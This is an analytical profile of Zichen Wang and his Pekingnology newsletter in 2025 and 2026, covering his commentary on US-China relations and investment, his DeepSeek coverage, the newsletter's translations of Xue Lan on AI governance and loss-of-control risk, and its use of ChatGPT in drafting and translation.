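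Wang told Americans that China has ordinary politics, in which ministries compete and the leaders who make five-year plans also make "stupid mistakes". His example was electric cars, where he said state-owned carmakers with foreign partners had fallen behind while newer private companies succeeded. Weisenthal objected that the joint-venture rules had still protected those private companies, because foreign carmakers could not operate fully independently in China. Wang joked that this might be good advice for Washington. His account also left out local government. A year later, Pekingnology covered a study that credited both local government and private firms with reshaping the industry.

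Wang also complained that Chinese leaders publicly received American scholars and business people, such as Graham Allison, while Washington met their Chinese counterparts quietly. A year earlier, he had called Beijing's engagement with Allison "damage control", but on an American podcast he gave the more flattering description that it was a sign of openness. The two descriptions may both be accurate.

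Weisenthal also raised CCG's ties to the party and said that Rubio had criticised Princeton's policy school in 2018 for inviting a CCG scholar. Weisenthal had almost certainly confused the school, then named after Woodrow Wilson, with the Wilson Center in Washington. Wang didn't correct him. He joked that people who linked him to the United Front were demoting him, because at Xinhua he had been "proper" government personnel. He offered to explain how state and non-governmental think tanks differ, but Weisenthal moved on to private companies.

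### Back at CCG

Wang returned to CCG in July 2025 and soon commented in ChinaFile discussions on China's relations with Europe and the United States. According to Wang, he became CCG's deputy secretary-general in December. His about page listed no newer position at the end of October 2026.

In the podcast episode *Bridging the Narrative*, released on December 30, 2025, CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, asked how Wang's storytelling had changed between official media and a think tank. His interviews with Bloomberg suggest part of the answer. In 2021 he talked about telling a Chinese story from a Chinese perspective, but by 2025 he said he was trying to "normalize China", which leaves more room to discuss the country's failures.

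He has also taken part in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between scholars and former officials. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York organisation, published related reports in July 2025 and June 2026. An invitation to such talks is a sign of trust, but it is weak evidence of how much influence a participant has.

Wang has written for the Financial Times, The Guardian and Foreign Policy. His Foreign Policy article of March 16, 2026, listed on the aggregator QOSHE as *'Made in America' Should Accept Chinese Investment* (2026), starts from a contradiction in Trump's economic message. Trump cared whether factories were in America and employed Americans, not where the money came from, unless it came from China.

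Ten days later Wang set out his proposal in *US-China Trade Negotiations*, an interview with the US-China Business Council, the trade group for American companies in China. He wanted Washington to distinguish between "what is genuinely sensitive and what is merely Chinese". It should refuse any investment that gave Chinese companies control of a critical part of the economy, privileged access to sensitive data or lasting leverage through software and remote updates. It should consider other investments, subject to audits, limits on remote access and a commitment to American production.

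The test is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds. He names cars and batteries as promising sectors, and modern cars collect data and receive remote software updates. Much would therefore depend on whether American regulators could verify the safeguards, and his opponents are least likely to trust a Chinese company on that point.

In the same interview, he blamed many foreign companies' troubles in China on excessive official intervention, local protectionism and the privileges of state-owned firms, and said most private Chinese companies faced similar constraints. He called progress on reform "limited". He was closer to the official position on the trade surplus, saying that Beijing understood foreign concerns but could not change trade flows quickly.

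By the autumn of 2026 Pekingnology had become more of a shared publication. Five of the twelve posts listed between October 12 and November 2 carried Wang's byline. Two were articles by Wang Huiyao, his boss, and another reported a former commerce minister's remarks at a CCG forum. But the list also included messages shared by a criminal-defence lawyer and a paper arguing that China's social security system fails to narrow inequality.

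None of the twelve headlines announced *Understanding China's Economy*, a book that Wang co-edited and that Palgrave Macmillan had scheduled for October.

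## AI as a subject and a tool of Pekingnology, 2025 and 2026

Wang was at Princeton when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, alarmed American investors in January 2025. On January 27, while shares in the chipmaker Nvidia were down 13.5%, he wrote the introduction to Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. The post translates the columnist Zhu Ang's June 2020 interview with Lu Zhengzhe, chief executive of High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns and funds DeepSeek. Wang knew of only two first-person accounts from DeepSeek, both interviews with its founder, and the newsletter ChinaTalk had already translated them. So he looked for another Chinese text that foreigners had missed, as he had with Huawei in 2021.

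Lu talks mostly about picking shares. High-Flyer trained neural networks on market and economic data to predict prices, and its software then made the trades. His remarks about staff and machines are more relevant to DeepSeek. The firm had 120 people developing its strategies, more than half of them in AI, IT or research. It had spent nearly 200 million yuan on computing in three years and was putting about 70% of its revenue back into research. Lu was promoting his firm, but the interview shows that DeepSeek's parent had a supercomputer and experience training neural networks well before DeepSeek became famous.

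In his summary, Wang mistakenly writes that High-Flyer had spread its strategies "to manage over 50 billion yuan in assets". Lu said the strategies could handle that much, but reported assets of a little over 20 billion yuan.

Wang also wrote that the Chinese government had spent the past year cracking down on computer-driven trading, which was High-Flyer's business. He expected that China hawks in the West and the Chinese government would now both say that Beijing had been cultivating DeepSeek all along, and he added "LOL". As evidence, he quotes The Wall Street Journal on High-Flyer's losses in early 2024 and on the exchanges' three-day freeze of another fund's accounts. This evidence is about trading. A government can punish speculators and still help AI researchers, and Wang doesn't show whether DeepSeek received such help.

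### A small but growing subject

AI remained a minor subject for Pekingnology in 2026. The newsletter's *Sitemap* (2026) lists about 163 posts up to mid-November, and only 13 of the headlines are plainly about AI. Most of the others concern China's economy and foreign relations. But 11 of the 13 date from about July onwards, so coverage of AI was growing. They cover jobs, healthcare, Chinese AI companies and the views of Huawei executives. Wang Huiyao, CCG's president, wrote two of them under the name Henry Huiyao Wang, and readers could mistake his opinions for Zichen Wang's.

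The AI scholar who appears most often is Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) confirms that he chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The committee drew up the principles that guided China's early AI rules, so Xue helped design the system he describes. He also speaks directly to foreigners, as in June, when he discussed Chinese regulation in English on a podcast, Sinica's *Agile Governance*.

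Xue first appeared in the 2026 posts in early May, in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders, a left-wing US senator, had held a public discussion at the Capitol on the dangers of advanced AI, which Xue and another Chinese researcher, Zeng Yi, joined online. He was breaking with both parties' view of AI as a race against China, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Critics attacked him for including the Chinese guests, and Pekingnology summarised the criticism and published a transcript so that readers could see "what was actually said".

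Xue told Sanders that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented. People were uncertain about the risks, technology changed faster than rules, and geopolitics kept the major AI countries apart. He called the idea of a US-China AI race inaccurate and proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could work together, for example on safety standards.

Pekingnology's transcript is useful but needs checking. In it, Xue says regulators should avoid heavy punishment "when it may not work". *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, gives the phrase as "when nudge may work". The two phrases sound alike, and the institute's version makes better sense because it gives a reason to prefer gentle measures. But the institute may have published prepared or tidied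 remarks, so only a recording could settle what he said.

Pekingnology also gives inconsistent dates for the event. The post places it on "Last Friday (April 30)", although April 30 was a Thursday, and a later post dates it to May. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that it took place on the evening of Wednesday, April 29. It was already April 30 in Beijing by then, which probably explains part of the confusion.

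### Xue on who will win

In early August, Pekingnology published *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), a translation of a speech Xue had given at a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy. Another Tsinghua institute had posted the Chinese text on WeChat on July 30. Xue reviewed and revised the English, according to the introduction, which doesn't name a translator.

Xue argues against technological determinism, the belief that better models will transform society by themselves. Outside a few sectors, he says, companies have invested heavily in AI and seen disappointing returns. Years ago, some AI systems reportedly read medical images more accurately than doctors, but it was unclear who would take responsibility for a mistake. Californian officials once told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway routes, but they expected slow adoption because drivers' unions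 opposed them.

His main example is the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz's prototype, cars were toys for the rich. Between about 1910 and 1945 they became part of ordinary life, as Ford cut the price of a Model T from $850 to $300 and governments built roads. Petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights followed. After the Second World War cars reshaped society, creating suburbs and making countries dependent on imported oil. Xue compares today's language models to early car engines.

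He thinks AI needs three kinds of support:

- **Physical infrastructure:** chips, data centres, networks and electricity.
- **Institutions:** rules on who owns data and who is liable when a system fails, along with audits and certification.
- **Organisations and culture:** companies that redesign their work around AI, and a public that trusts it.

Countries or industries that coordinate all this will gain "a genuine advantage" in a long competition. Xue believes China starts from a good position because its public is unusually positive about AI, though he notes that confidence varies with age, education and occupation.

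Xue's argument explains convincingly why a working technology can spread slowly, but it is weaker as a forecast of who will win. The history of the car shows that roads and rules mattered, but Xue doesn't compare countries that introduced them early with countries that introduced them late. Cars also needed new roads, whereas much AI software runs on phones and computers that people already own, so it may spread faster than his comparison implies. And people can be optimistic about AI before they have much experience of its failures, which is different from the lasting trust his system requires.

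The newsletter's presentation is a little bolder than the speech. Xue's Chinese title, 人工智能技术的社会应用——治理挑战, is about the social application of AI technology and the challenges of governing it. Pekingnology translates it almost word for word but adds a subtitle about "the winners of the AI era". The subtitle is a fair reading of Xue's conclusion, but it puts the emphasis on competition.

### Xue on China's responsibility

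The other post on Xue, listed in the sitemap as *Xue Lan: China's AI Responsibility and Global Action*, appeared by early September. In it, Pekingnology (2026) translated a late-July interview from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Yang Qiaochu interviewed Xue around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping gave the main speech. The English introduction presents the interview as background to US-China talks on AI planned for mid-September. It names no translator and, unlike the August post, doesn't mention a review by Xue.

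Xue explains national attitudes through history. Europe and the United States lived through the painful adjustments of earlier industrial revolutions, while China received the resulting technologies when they were already mature. Now that China is among the leaders, he says, it has a responsibility to explore the way forward, as the first industrial countries did.

Yang asked whether China's approach meant responding early to problems or preventing them. Xue said it depended on the type of risk: people misusing AI, humans losing control of it, or AI disrupting society. He considers loss of control the most worrying. The first two risks have begun to appear, while the third is only starting because society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale. This suggests that governments have the most time to prepare for social disruption, but Xue doesn't examine which risks they can prevent. He says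 only that preparation is essential, because a technology that once took decades to absorb can now arrive "like a tsunami".

Xue is firmer about control, saying that AI may become humanity's partner but that people must keep ultimate control of it. When Yang asked whether a pause in development could work, Xue described the danger of AI improving itself without human engineers and said that stage "must be avoided". He didn't say whether a pause would prevent it.

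It was politically safe to raise this danger in People's Daily in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi had just made his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But Xue's concern predated Xi's remark. At the Sanders event in April, Zeng had named Xue among the backers of a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

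The interview is much less critical when it turns to China's government. Yang often asks leading questions, and one section is about what AI governance reveals about Chinese Communists. Xue says that no other country guides AI as proactively as China, and that China quickly introduces laws when problems emerge. Later he says that lawmaking must be cautious and therefore tends to lag behind the technology. At the Capitol, he had reconciled these two claims by explaining that China acts quickly, accepts gaps in its rules and fills them later.

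He also defends the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, as a complement to the United Nations. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another DigiChina contributor, sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an organisation can support the UN and still increase China's influence.

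Xue's tone also changed with his audience. In April he had urged Americans to cooperate, but in People's Daily he said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States on global initiatives, which made China's leadership more important. That soon looked too pessimistic, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that the two sides had met. China's ambassador then said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and would talk again in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). By publishing the Capitol transcript, the Tsinghua speech and the People's Daily interview, Pekingnology lets English readers compare what Xue tells different audiences.

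The interview's Chinese headline is 当AI对人主体性的挑战摆上台面,我们该怎么办? Pekingnology translates it as "What Should We Do When AI's Challenge to Human Agency Comes to the Fore?" The translation is accurate and reads well, but 主体性 (zhutixing) means being a subject and not merely an object, which is broader than the ability to act that "agency" suggests. Arcesati writes that an essay in the party's main theory journal extended human control to include human "subjectivity", probably a translation of the same Chinese word. Someone reading only English could easily miss the connection.

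### Wang's own opinions on AI

None of these arguments should be attributed to Wang, who doesn't appear to have said publicly what he thinks about AI risk, how governments should regulate AI, or what the US-China talks should achieve. One possible exception is the autumn post *China Signals What It Wants From the Next China-U.S. AI Talks*, but judging by its headline, it describes Beijing's aims. When Odd Lots asked him in 2025 about training a rival country's AI talent, he talked about the value of personal contacts in a crisis. His joke about DeepSeek is the nearest he has come to a signed opinion on AI policy, but its main subject is governments taking credit for private success.

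Wang's choice of texts is some evidence of his interests as editor. The posts on Xue discuss loss of control and cooperation with Washington. But they also suit a think tank whose president was calling for US-China cooperation on AI in the same newsletter, so they are weak evidence of what Wang personally believes.

### ChatGPT in the newsroom

Wang has been much more open about how he uses AI. He writes on Pekingnology's about page that the newsletter uses AI widely, "especially ChatGPT". For translations, a model often produces the first draft, which people then check against the Chinese, correct and edit. For commentary, Wang "almost always" develops the points and the logic between them himself. ChatGPT then helps turn them into prose, "essentially sewing the ideas together into a more readable draft", and polishes the English, which is not his first language. He checks and edits every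 piece, and admits that some readers may think the result sounds AI-generated.

This probably helps explain how a small team, in which Yuxuan Jia also plays a large part, can publish about one post every two days. It also removes one reason for readers to be careful. The newsletter's early posts had spelling mistakes, but a model writes fluent English even when a fact is wrong. The August translation, for instance, dates Ford's introduction of the Model T to 1913, the year of the moving assembly line, although the car went on sale in 1908. It also misspells the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane's name. The mistakes may come from the speech, the model or an editor, but they remained after both the newsletter's checks and Xue's own review.

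Anyone quoting Xue from Pekingnology should therefore call the words a translation and check the Chinese if the argument depends on a particular term. The August speech is safer to quote as Xue's position because he approved the English, whereas there is no assurance that he approved the English of the People's Daily interview. He also revised the English of the speech, so it may differ from what he said in Chinese.

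Readers can fairly hold Wang to the arguments in his commentary, since he takes responsibility for them, but they shouldn't read much into a single adjective that ChatGPT may have supplied. That makes it harder to find implied meanings in his recent work the way Geremie Barmé did in his earlier writing.
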